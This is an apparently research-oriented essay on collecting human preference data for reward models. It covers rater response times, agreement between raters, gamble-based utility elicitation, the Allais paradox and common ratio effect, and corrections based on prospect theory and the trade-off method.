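Raters can judge entire systems instead of rating individual responses and having those ratings averaged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this with stories by human writers and four sizes of the language model GPT-3. Each crowdworker read five stories from every source and answered questions such as "what is the % chance that writer A is better than writer E?". The same crowdworkers also rated one story from each source from 1 to 5.

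Based on earlier research, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected five results: people would prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, prefer the human writers to the smallest model, and have no preference between the human writers and the largest model. The average probabilities from 90 crowdworkers matched all five. For example, people gave the largest model a 57.5% chance of being better than the second largest. The ratings matched only two and put the human writers significantly below the largest model.

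The system-level questions had an advantage in this comparison because they drew on five stories per source, while the ratings covered only one. Some of the difference may therefore come from people having read more. In a second experiment, with images, people who had seen only one example from each system were surprisingly sure which was better, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing at least four.

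The method is also expensive per result. The story experiment paid 100 crowdworkers $5 each for about 20 minutes, or $500 for five comparisons between systems. The image experiment recruited 60 people at $3 each, and 29 remained after exclusions for ignoring instructions, not being a native speaker or giving contradictory probabilities, so each usable participant cost about $6.

The answers help people choose between finished systems, but they are hard to use for training because they don't show which responses made one system better. They also don't measure how strong a preference is, since a rater can be 95% sure that one system is better and still think the difference is trivial.

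### Response times and agreement between raters

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a rater takes could indicate how far apart two responses are, with no extra work for the rater. This time also depends on reading speed and response length, so *ResponseRank* compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. It trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster choices in each group. It uses only the order of the times, so one very slow answer can't distort the result.

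With simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance using only 61–83% as much data. But reward models trained with real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between text responses, even when the comparisons were grouped by rater and by text length. The workers had also answered questions about how strong each preference was and the reasons for it, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Response times from a simpler task might be more informative.

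Agreement between raters worked better. MultiPref has four judgments of every pair, and treating unanimous choices as stronger improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. The model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley-Terry baseline. But a developer who normally collects one judgment per pair would have to pay for three more, which would cost much more than using fewer pairs would save. Like choice frequencies, agreement can also mislead, since raters may all agree even when the difference is minor, such as a spelling mistake. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

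### What the alternatives leave untested

Payments, response times and agreement don't show whether a rater's choices follow expected utility theory because, like ordinary comparisons, they all concern responses that the rater would get for certain. A test of the independence axiom needs at least two choices by the same person, with the probabilities changed between them in a way that shouldn't affect the preference if the axiom holds.

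System-level judgments come closer to gamble questions, because a system that produces varied responses is a lottery. But raters see only a sample of its output and don't know the probabilities. To test independence, a developer would have to mix each system with the same third system and ask raters to compare the mixtures. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky designed their method to avoid assuming independence, so it works for raters who violate expected utility, but it can't identify them.

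### Language models as raters

Language models could answer thousands of gamble questions for very little money. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for lotteries are closer to expected utility, so their answers might even be more coherent than people's. But coherent answers may not represent what people want. Suppose a model consistently gives the pharmacist referral a utility of 0.5, while human raters give it 0.7. The model will accept a gamble with a 60% chance of the correct answer, which the humans would refuse. Even if the model's choices satisfy every axiom, they could lead to a policy that takes more risk than people want.

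The same problem affects the use of Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that each individual has coherent preferences. If a model answers on people's behalf, its coherence satisfies that assumption only for the model itself. Its answers can stand in for people's only if they predict what those people would choose.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models can judge importance. Whitfill and Slocum asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the importance of the difference between two responses from 1 to 10. When they weighted the test examples by these ratings, CDPO led DPO by 3 percentage points, compared with 4 points when they used the labelers' stated amounts. The model and the labelers therefore seem to have judged some of the same differences important. The test did not cover risk, so a developer would still need human answers to a sample of gambles to check a model's predictions. It would be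 safer to have a model help choose the probabilities, because a bad guess would only make a question less informative.

### A budget of 100 rater hours

Suppose a rater takes 50 seconds to read a response, 20 seconds to make an ordinary comparison and 30 seconds to answer a bound query. Thirty seconds is close to the minimum in Hui and Boutilier's study. A comparison then takes two minutes because the rater reads two responses, and a gamble question takes three minutes because the rater reads three. With 100 hours of rater time, a developer can collect 3,000 comparisons or 2,000 answers to gamble questions.

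Raters spend most of this time reading, so asking several gambles about the same three responses takes less time per gamble. Five gambles take five minutes in total, so each takes as long as half a comparison, instead of one and a half for a gamble asked alone. The table shows how much rater time several options would take. The reading and answering times are assumptions, except that the willingness-to-pay row uses the labelers' estimate of 6–10% and the whole-systems row uses the length of the story experiment.

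| Data collected | Hours | Comparisons displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Response times for all comparisons | 0 | 0 |
| Willingness to pay for all comparisons | 6–9 | 170–270 |
| 600 gambles, five on each of 120 prompts | 10 | 300 |
| 600 gambles, one on each of 600 prompts | 30 | 900 |
| 3,000 gambles, 25 on each of 120 prompts | 30 | 900 |
| Judgments of whole systems by 100 people | 33 | 1,000 |

Giving up 300 of 3,000 comparisons increases the random error in the remaining data by only about 5%. The benefit to the developer depends on how the reward model uses the gambles. If β is 8 and the probabilities are well chosen, five answers measure the utility of a single response with a standard error of about 0.11, which is too imprecise to separate a utility of 0.7 from one of 0.8. A standard error of 0.05 requires 25 answers per response, which the fifth row allows for.

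If all the responses instead share one curve from reward to utility, the 600 answers together can determine its height in the middle of the scale to within about 0.01. This assumes the curve has the right shape. Checking this requires many different responses, which is a reason to spread the gambles over more prompts despite the extra reading.

Gambles across prompts take longer, since the rater has to read two responses to each of two prompts. One such question takes nearly four minutes, enough time for almost two comparisons. Asking raters about their willingness to pay is a quicker way to learn how much each prompt matters, if the developer accepts the assumption about money.

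Excluding raters can change these figures considerably. If only 29 in 60 raters gave usable answers, as in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's image experiment, 600 usable gambles would take about 21 hours and displace 620 comparisons. A short probability test at the start would avoid most of this loss, because raters who fail it can still do ordinary comparisons.

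## Testing whether raters' choices fit expected utility

A rater who understands the probabilities in a gamble can still make choices that no utility function explains. The best-known examples come from two thought experiments that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 to challenge expected utility theory.

### Allais's two problems

The first, now called the common consequence problem, consists of two choices. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, give the original numbers:

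- Option A is 100 million francs for certain. Option B is a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Option C is an 11% chance of 100 million. Option D is a 10% chance of 500 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

Many people choose A and then D. With amounts in millions, an expected utility maximiser who prefers A to B has

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

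Replacing the 89% chance of 100 million with an 89% chance of nothing on both sides gives

0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is the expected utility of D, so this person must also prefer C to D. Choosing A and D therefore violates the independence axiom.

In the common ratio problem, all the winning chances shrink by the same factor. Allais's version, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) quote in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, first offers 100 million francs for certain or a 98% chance of 500 million. It then offers a 1% chance of 100 million or a 0.98% chance of 500 million. If u(0) = 0, preferring the sure amount means

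u(100) > 0.98 u(500), and therefore 0.01 u(100) > 0.0098 u(500).

Someone who takes the sure amount must also take the 1% chance.

### The common ratio test with responses

A developer can give raters the same test with three replies to one prompt: an excellent one, an adequate one and a useless one.

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adequate reply for certain | 80% chance of the excellent reply |
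| 2 | 25% chance of the adequate reply | 20% chance of the excellent reply |

If a gamble fails, the user gets the useless reply. If the excellent reply has a utility of 1 and the useless one 0, a rater who chooses the adequate reply in question 1 values it at 0.8 or more. A rater who chooses the 20% chance in question 2 values the adequate reply at 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 or less. Unless the adequate reply's utility is exactly 0.8, a rater who makes both choices has violated independence, and the developer's estimate will depend on which kind of question the rater answered more often.

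The chance of a useless reply may affect raters' choices as much as certainty does. In both of Allais's problems, the certain option is also the only one that rules out getting nothing. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) separated the two explanations by varying the common consequence over six amounts from $0 to $20. Of 96 participants, 52% chose consistently with expected utility. Another 14% took the riskier option only when both options could pay nothing, and nobody showed the pattern that a special liking for certainty would produce. Further tests that replaced zero with $1 suggested that people were reacting to zero itself, not just to a small amount. A poor reply that still helps a little might therefore produce fewer violations than a useless one, so the test should use the same worst anchor as the developer's other gamble questions.

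### What the experiments found

Kahneman and Tversky made the common ratio effect famous in 1979 with smaller sums. Echenique and Tserenjigmid report that 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them switched from the safer option to the riskier one. The exact share is unknown because the raw data are lost.

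Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 143 later versions of the experiment, with 14,909 pairs of choices from 39 articles. They compared how many people switched in the direction Allais described with how many switched the other way. The usual effect appeared in 59.4% of the versions, the reverse in 10.5%, and neither in 30.1%. The common consequence effect is less reliable, since their companion analysis of 81 designs found it in 46.9% and the reverse in 19.8%.

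We can't tell from these counts whether people violate expected utility, because random errors can produce the same imbalance. Suppose a rater values the adequate reply at 0.9 and makes the additive errors described earlier, with a β of 8. The rater chooses the safer option 69% of the time in question 1, but 55% of the time in question 2, where the gap in expected utility is a quarter as large. If the errors are independent, the rater shows the common ratio pattern 31% of the time and its reverse 17% of the time, even though the rater's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility.

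For a rater who values the adequate reply at 0.7, the two percentages swap. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether most people prefer the safer or the riskier option in the first question. Experimenters have usually picked amounts that make most people prefer the safer one, and in that case errors produce the same pattern as the effect.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking for valuations. For instance, a participant might state what certain amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then what amount they would need to have a 25% chance of receiving for it to be as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be equal. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no systematic difference between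 the amounts in the direction of the common ratio effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations can be biased too. Suppose utility is the square root of money and a gamble has a utility of 4, so it is worth $16. If errors shift the utility to 3 or 5 equally often, the person states $9 or $25, which average $17. If halving the chances doubles the effect of the errors, the utility shifts to 2 or 6 and the person states $4 or $36, which average $20. The averages differ even though the person's preferences satisfy expected utility.

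A valuation test with responses can avoid this bias by varying the probability of the excellent reply. The rater answers a standard gamble about the adequate reply, then a lottery equivalent with a 25% chance of the adequate reply. Dividing the second answer by 0.25 should give the first. With the anchors fixed at 1 and 0, symmetric errors in utility become symmetric errors in probability and average out, unless many answers fall at the ends of the scale. But careless answers are a serious problem, because someone who leaves the slider at 50% in the second question appears to value the adequate reply at 2, twice as much as the excellent one.

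### The majority test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend returning to choices but using a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the rater chooses the safer option more than half the time in question 1 and the riskier option more than half the time in question 2. The rater in the example above passes, because they chose the safer option more than half the time in both questions (69% and 55%).

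By this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of the experiments. The majority test also seems able to detect real violations. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who weights probabilities unevenly, it detected the violation in 9,727 of 10,000 simulated experiments. A more lenient criterion that McGranaghan and colleagues discussed, which allows almost any pattern of errors, detected it in only 3.

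When choices are pooled across raters, the majority can still change between the questions even if every rater's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose 60% of raters value the adequate reply at 0.95 and 40% value it at 0.2, and all have a β of 20. In question 1, 57% of all choices favour the safer option. In question 2, the share falls to 43%, because the first group's preference for the safer option becomes hard to see in its choices while the second group's preference for the riskier option remains fairly clear. Repeating the questions and testing each rater separately avoids this problem.

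In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make every choice 11 times, and all the students contradicted themselves at least once. To separate preferences from errors, the researchers used response times, which can replace assumptions about the noise. They inferred a preference for x over y if, for every time limit, x was chosen within that limit at least as often as y.

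The test identified a preference in 89% of cases. In one of the three common ratio problems, 61% of participants with identified preferences preferred the riskier option when the chances were small, but only 9% preferred it when the safer option was certain. The figures were 65% and 12% in the second problem, and 52% and 14% in the third. Random errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Where the effect appears

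These students faced numbers close to the classic ones, such as 16 Swiss francs for certain against an 80% chance of 21, then the same prizes with both chances divided by four. McGranaghan and colleagues had tested a wider range. A follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), used 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities, and did find both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers. The common ratio effect was larger when the chances were cut more and vanished when they were cut only a little. The common consequence effect reversed over much of the range. The two studies suggest that the common ratio effect is real but limited to certain kinds of question.

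Even someone who strongly violates expected utility will pass most tests if the prizes and probabilities are chosen arbitrarily. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took one set of preferences with uneven probability weighting and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 (10.5%) produced the common ratio pattern, and in all of these the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. In the other combinations, one option was so much better that the weighting didn't affect the choice. Replies have no expected value in dollars, but a developer can find similarly close choices by measuring each rater's indifference probability and testing near it.

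In Blavatskyy and colleagues' data, stating simple probabilities instead of describing a gamble in stages raised the share of people showing the common ratio pattern by about 21 percentage points. The pattern was also more common when the middle prize was close to the highest. A developer should therefore run the test with the same wording and quality of replies as the gamble questions that train the reward model.

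Almost all this evidence concerns money. Blavatskyy and colleagues left out the few experiments they found with other outcomes, including one with electric shocks. Kahneman and Tversky included a problem about holidays in Europe, but no one in these experiments chose between texts, let alone on behalf of someone else. The size of the effect for chatbot replies is unknown, so a developer has to measure it.

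### A protocol for a rater pool

1. **Choose the replies.** Use one prompt with short replies and an adequate reply that a pilot group values at about 0.8, since the effect is strongest when the riskier option has a high chance of success.
2. **Find the switching point.** Estimate each rater's indifference probability from eight bound queries and round it to a multiple of 4%. Then randomly assign the rater a test probability eight percentage points above or below it.
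3. **Ask the two test questions 11 times each.** A rater who switches at 80% and is assigned the lower probability compares the adequate reply for certain with a 72% chance of the excellent one, then a 25% chance with an 18% chance. Swap the options' positions between repetitions and put other questions in between, because raters will remember replies more easily than sums of money.
4. **Check for dominated choices.** Using the same replies, ask the earlier check question (60% against 80%) and a scaled-down version (15% against 20%) twice each. If they make many more mistakes on the second pair, errors have more influence when the chances are small.
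5. **Apply the majority test to each rater.** Count the raters whose majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, and those whose majority switches the other way.

Step 2 uses random assignment because 11 repetitions don't eliminate errors. In the original test, the majority choices of the rater who values the adequate reply at 0.9 would show the common ratio pattern 33% of the time and the reverse pattern 6% of the time. These percentages swap for a rater tested equally far on the other side of the switching point, so the errors cancel across the pool. McGranaghan and colleagues balanced the choice questions in their 2026 study for the same reason.

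The balance doesn't help classify an individual rater, so the developer can require the rater to choose the safer option at least 9 times out of 11 in the first question and the riskier option at least 9 times out of 11 in the second. If a rater actually prefers the safer option in the second question, errors will produce that many riskier choices at most 3.3% of the time, provided that the errors are independent and don't change which option the rater usually chooses.

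To compare the two counts from step 5, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores everyone who doesn't switch. If a share b of raters switches in the common ratio direction and a share c switches the other way, the number of raters needed is roughly

n = 7.85 (b + c) / (b − c)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The protocol takes each rater about 20 minutes if they spend 30 seconds on each answer and read the replies carefully once.

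| Common ratio switches | Reverse switches | Raters needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 79 | 26 |
| 20% | 10% | 236 | 79 |
| 15% | 10% | 785 | 262 |

In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' data, the gap between the two kinds of switch was 37 to 54 percentage points. The gap under this protocol would be perhaps half as large, because raters tested above their switching point already choose the riskier option in the first question. If the effect is as large for replies as for money, about 80 raters should be enough to detect it. A test with far fewer raters could miss a moderate effect, so finding no significant difference would not show that those raters satisfy expected utility.

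The developer should report the results both with and without raters who fail the dominance check. Before each choice, Bernheim and colleagues asked people to fill in a table with the chance and payment of every possible result. When the tables were correct, people chose the safer option 15 percentage points more often if it was certain than if the chances were scaled down. When the tables contained errors, the difference was only 8 points. Excluding confused raters may therefore make the measured effect larger.

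### Whether a violation is a mistake

Suppose a fault makes the chatbot give a useless reply three times in four, whatever the rater chooses. If there is no fault, the rater's choice gives the user either the adequate reply for certain or an 80% chance of the excellent one. The overall chances are 25% and 20%, as in question 2. A rater with the common ratio pattern would pick the gamble in advance, but would want to switch to the adequate reply on learning there was no fault. When Kahneman and Tversky tested a two-stage gamble like this, the majority chose very differently from people who saw only the overall chances. Since only the description had changed, at least some of these choices are hard to defend.

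Allais thought the pattern was reasonable and published it in an article on the behaviour of "rational man" facing risk. He argued that outcomes complement each other. A 1% chance of nothing spoils an otherwise certain fortune, but an extra 1% hardly matters to someone who will probably get nothing anyway. On this view, the value of a possible outcome depends on what else could happen, which the independence axiom rules out.

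This argument seems weaker when a rater chooses for someone else. A person who gives up a guaranteed fortune and wins nothing may bitterly regret it, but a chatbot user who gets a useless reply normally doesn't know that an adequate one could have been guaranteed. The user doesn't share the rater's discomfort about giving up certainty, so a developer who wants to represent users' interests has some reason to leave that discomfort out.

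Evidence on whether the pattern comes from confusion is mixed. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, gave Kahneman and Tversky's problems to about 1,800 people online. The effects linked to certainty appeared only among people who were good with numbers. People who were less good with numbers tended to choose whichever option had the smaller chance of the worst result. A rater who always does this will pass the common ratio test without weighing the replies' utilities. But in a Dutch experiment that Blavatskyy and colleagues describe, the general public violated expected utility more often than students did.

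The results also depend on how people express their preferences. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* found that the most common choices followed Allais's pattern, but the most common happiness ratings for the same gambles were consistently risk-averse. The pattern may therefore come partly from the act of choosing.

Bernheim and colleagues ask whether such choices are "improvable", meaning that a helper who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and reasoned perfectly would choose differently. The three methods they compare disagree about the common ratio effect. Checks of people's understanding give no sign that the effect is a mistake. Comparing it with errors in similar riskless tasks suggests that it is, while people's stated confidence suggests that those who don't show the effect are the ones making a mistake. The researchers conclude that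 the last two methods are unreliable in their current form. Random error could also have contributed to the 15-point effect they found, since people chose the safer option most of the time in both cases, 74% when it was certain and about 59% when the chances were scaled down.

A more direct approach is to show raters their conflicting answers and let them reconsider. They should see both the argument about the fault and Allais's reply, in random order, and be told that they may keep both answers. Otherwise they may revise to please the developer. If a rater changes an answer, the developer learns which of the two they stand by and can use it to estimate the utility. Repeating the test with new replies a week later would show whether the rater has adopted the principle or only corrected one answer.

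Some raters will understand the argument and keep both answers. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could show that a person's standards are wrong when the person understands the options and chooses the best one by those standards. The developer has no good grounds for treating these raters' violations as errors, and no vNM utility function represents their preferences.

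## Correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion

If a rater's choices violate expected utility, the indifference probability from a standard gamble does not equal the rater's utility. A developer who knows how the rater distorts probabilities, and how much more heavily the rater weighs losses than gains, can try to infer the utility from the answer. Another approach is to ask questions in which the distortions cancel.

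### Cumulative prospect theory

Economists usually describe these distortions with cumulative prospect theory, the revised version of the 1979 theory that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, presented. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a gain or loss of x dollars, the value is

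v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

An exponent below 1 means each additional dollar matters a little less. The loss aversion parameter, λ = 2.25, means losing $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 feels good.

The weights come from a curve that raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. For gains it is

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

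and for losses w⁻(p) has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. A 10% chance of a gain counts as 0.19, a 50% chance as 0.42 and a 90% chance as 0.71.

The theory is "cumulative" because the curve applies to the chance of getting an outcome or something better. Take a gamble with a 10% chance of an excellent response, an 80% chance of an adequate one and a 10% chance of a harmful one, all counted as gains. The excellent response gets the weight w⁺(0.1) = 0.19, the adequate one gets w⁺(0.9) − w⁺(0.1) = 0.53, and the harmful one gets the remaining 0.29 (the three add up to 1 before rounding). Both extremes therefore get more weight than their 10% probabilities. The 1979 version transformed each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative.

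The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, each student made many choices between gambles and sure amounts of money.

### Correcting a standard gamble

Suppose a rater says that the adequate response is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the excellent response and a 10% chance of the harmful one. Under expected utility, the adequate response has a utility of 0.90.

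If the rater weights probabilities as in the 1992 study and treats the harmful response as the reference point, so that everything better is a gain, the gamble is worth w⁺(0.9) × 1 + [1 − w⁺(0.9)] × 0, or w⁺(0.9). Since 0.9^0.61 is 0.938 and 0.1^0.61 is 0.245, their sum is 1.183. Raising that sum to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318, so the corrected utility is 0.938 / 1.318 = 0.71.

The sure response may be a more likely reference point. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, argue that people take their reference point from the option that stays the same while the questioner adjusts the other. In a standard gamble the probability changes and the sure response does not. The same holds for a series of bound queries about one response. If the sure response has utility u, the excellent response is a gain of 1 − u and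 the harmful one a loss of u. The rater is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u, so u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ w⁻(1 − p)].

For the 10% chance of a loss, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. Their sum, 1.134, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.200, so w⁻(0.1) = 0.204 / 1.200 = 0.170. The corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65. The exponent 0.88 isn't used because it describes how people value money, and the unknown here is the value of the response.

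| Stated probability | Utility under expected utility | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Corrections of this size can change which policy ranks higher. A rater whose indifference point for the pharmacist referral is 70% seems to prefer it to a policy that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. With a corrected utility of 0.53 or 0.42, the referral ranks below that policy.

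### Prospect theory for measurement, expected utility for decisions

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) argue for such corrections in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. Analysts normally use expected utility twice, first to infer utilities from people's answers and then to calculate the best decision. The first use assumes that people follow the theory, which they often don't, while the second assumes only that it is a good standard for decisions. The paper therefore proposes interpreting the answers with prospect theory and then choosing the option with the highest expected utility. It recommends its correction formulas for cases where an analyst can't work with people individually to help them correct their own biases. Most developers with a large pool of raters are in that position.

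Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tried this on 48 people who answered both standard gambles and certainty equivalents. The two formats gave systematically different utilities under expected utility, but the difference disappeared after correction with the 1992 parameters. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, got a similar result when they compared standard gambles with time trade-offs, in which people say how many healthy years are worth as much as a longer life in poor health. They measured weighting, loss aversion and the curvature of utility in their own study instead of borrowing parameters, and the corrected values no longer differed significantly for any of three health states. A time trade-off involves no risk, so this agreement is harder to explain as an error shared by two gamble formats, though it doesn't prove that the corrected values are right.

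Correcting an answer also means overruling the rater who gave it. The rater above would refuse a gamble with a 60% chance of the correct answer, but a policy trained on the corrected utility takes it. The correction may help a rater who was confused, but it is hard to justify for one who understands the argument for independence and keeps the answer anyway.

The case for removing loss aversion seems stronger. The sure response becomes a reference point only because of how the developer asked the question, and the user never had it to lose.

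Either way, the correction doesn't make raters meet the individual premise of Harsanyi's theorem, because their actual preferences between gambles still violate expected utility.

### Group averages and individual raters

Using the 1992 parameters for everyone assumes that all raters distort probabilities and losses to the same degree. Tversky and Kahneman's own data were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation across students averaged only 0.55. *Measuring loss aversion under ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) found a median λ of 1.88 for gambles with known probabilities, but the middle half of its 71 participants ranged from 1.06 to 4.50. Varying λ over that range, with the weighting curves fixed, moves the utility implied by a stated probability of 90% from 0.80 to 0.48. This spread is larger than the whole correction from 0.90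 to 0.65.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues tested the correction more broadly by having 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states in five formats, in sessions at least a week apart. They compared all ten pairs of formats for each state at each of three durations. Under expected utility, six to nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. With the 1992 parameters, four to seven still did. With parameters fitted to each student, one to four did, but some improvement was guaranteed because the researchers chose those parameters to make the formats agree.

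The correction failed most clearly for lottery equivalents, which have no sure option. If we assume expected utility, the median answers for the milder health state over 13 years imply a utility of 0.58 from standard gambles and 0.46 from lottery equivalents. With the 1992 parameters, and the worst outcome as the reference point for the lottery equivalent, these become 0.34 and 0.68, so the gap grows and changes direction. The students apparently overweighted small probabilities less than the 1992 curve implies.

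With utility linear in years and no correction, the two formats without a sure option did not differ significantly from each other. A developer who can't measure each rater's probability weighting may therefore do better to use lottery equivalents and leave the answers uncorrected than to correct standard gambles with parameters estimated from other people.

There is also little reason to expect parameters estimated for money to fit judgments of text. Healthcare Economist's *Quality of life and prospect theory* (2016) reports an experiment by Arthur Attema and colleagues that used a percentage scale for quality of life, with 60% as the reference point. Under the usual curve for losses, the fall from 60% to 40% should feel larger than the fall from 40% to 20%, but participants found it smaller. A developer who asks raters to imagine responses of "60% quality" therefore can't assume the shape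 of the curve.

Loss aversion may be less sensitive to context. Some researchers have claimed that it vanishes when stakes are small, as they usually are for raters. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) reply in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* that these researchers may have confused loss aversion with probability weighting and diminishing sensitivity to larger sums. Loss aversion could also change when people choose for others. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* measures separate coefficients for choices about adults' and children's health, and a developer would want to measure λ in choices that raters make for users.

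A developer can measure it for each person. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* did so with members of the general public, though interviewers helped to collect the data. A developer can also estimate the weighting together with the rewards, but this requires assuming a form for both.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposed a method that needs no estimate of the probability weights. The questioner keeps the probabilities the same in every gamble and adjusts an outcome.

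Suppose a chatbot writes spreadsheet formulas that contain mistakes, and the outcome is the number of minutes a user loses fixing them, which depends on a coin flip. In the first question, the user loses 15 minutes on heads and 10 on tails under option A. Under option B, the user loses only 5 minutes on tails but more than 15 on heads. The rater says how many minutes on heads would make B exactly as bad as A. The developer uses that answer as the number of minutes lost on heads under option A in the next question, and repeats the process.

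| Question | Option A (heads, tails) | Option B (heads, tails) | Rater's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 10 | ?, 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 21, 10 | ?, 5 | 28 |
| 3 | 28, 10 | ?, 5 | 36 |
| 4 | 36, 10 | ?, 5 | 45 |

Let s be the weight that the rater gives to heads and t the weight for tails. The first answer means that

s × u(15) + t × u(10) = s × u(21) + t × u(5),

which we can rearrange as

s × [u(15) − u(21)] = t × [u(5) − u(10)].

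The second answer gives

s × [u(21) − u(28)] = t × [u(5) − u(10)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by s leaves u(15) − u(21) = u(21) − u(28). The move from 15 to 21 minutes is therefore as bad as the move from 21 to 28. Repeating the argument shows that all four steps lower utility by the same amount. If 15 minutes has a utility of 1 and 45 minutes a utility of 0, then 21, 28 and 36 minutes have utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

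The proof only requires s to be positive and the same in every question. Both conditions hold in cumulative prospect theory because the probability is always 50% and heads always brings the larger loss. Loss aversion also cancels because λ multiplies every term when all the outcomes are losses.

The weights do affect the rater's answers. If every minute of delay is equally bad, a rater who weights heads and tails equally will answer in steps of 5 minutes, and a rater who gives heads a weight of 0.4 and tails 0.6 will answer in steps of 7.5. But both sequences are evenly spaced, so both correctly show that utility falls by the same amount for each minute. The steps in the table grow from 6 minutes to 9, so each extra minute matters less to that rater as the delay gets longer.

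The rater doesn't need to know the probability. The questions could replace the coin with an uncertain event, such as whether the user's file is in an old format, as long as the rater considers that event equally likely in every question.

### Wakker and Deneffe's experiments

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 doctoral students, undergraduates and medical residents in Denmark and the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and compared two operations. In the first question, the common operation gave 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. The new operation gave 2 years with disease 1, and participants stated how many years it would have to give with disease 2 to be equally good. Four such answers formed the sequence. The researchers gave only vague information about how likely each disease was, to test the method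 under difficult conditions.

The session took about 20 minutes per person, including certainty equivalents and, for 20 people, standard gambles. The researchers excluded 13 of the 54 participants. One couldn't answer, five gave answers that implied preferring less to more, three left questions blank, and four found that no number of years was enough in the last question. For the other 41, the sequence started at 6 years and then averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew, so additional years added less and less utility.

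In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about investments whose returns depended on an election. Utility curves measured with the trade-off method had about the same shape for money and for years of life. With standard gambles, people appeared much more cautious about years of life than about money. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility, not from a different utility curve.

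We can also use their results to roughly test the 1992 correction by treating the trade-off utilities as correct and applying the formula for weighting and loss aversion to the average standard gamble answers.

| Utility from the trade-off method | Years of life: stated probability | Years of life: corrected | Money: stated probability | Money: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 0.31 | 36% | 0.22 |
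| 0.50 | 70% | 0.42 | 56% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 88% | 0.61 | 79% | 0.50 |

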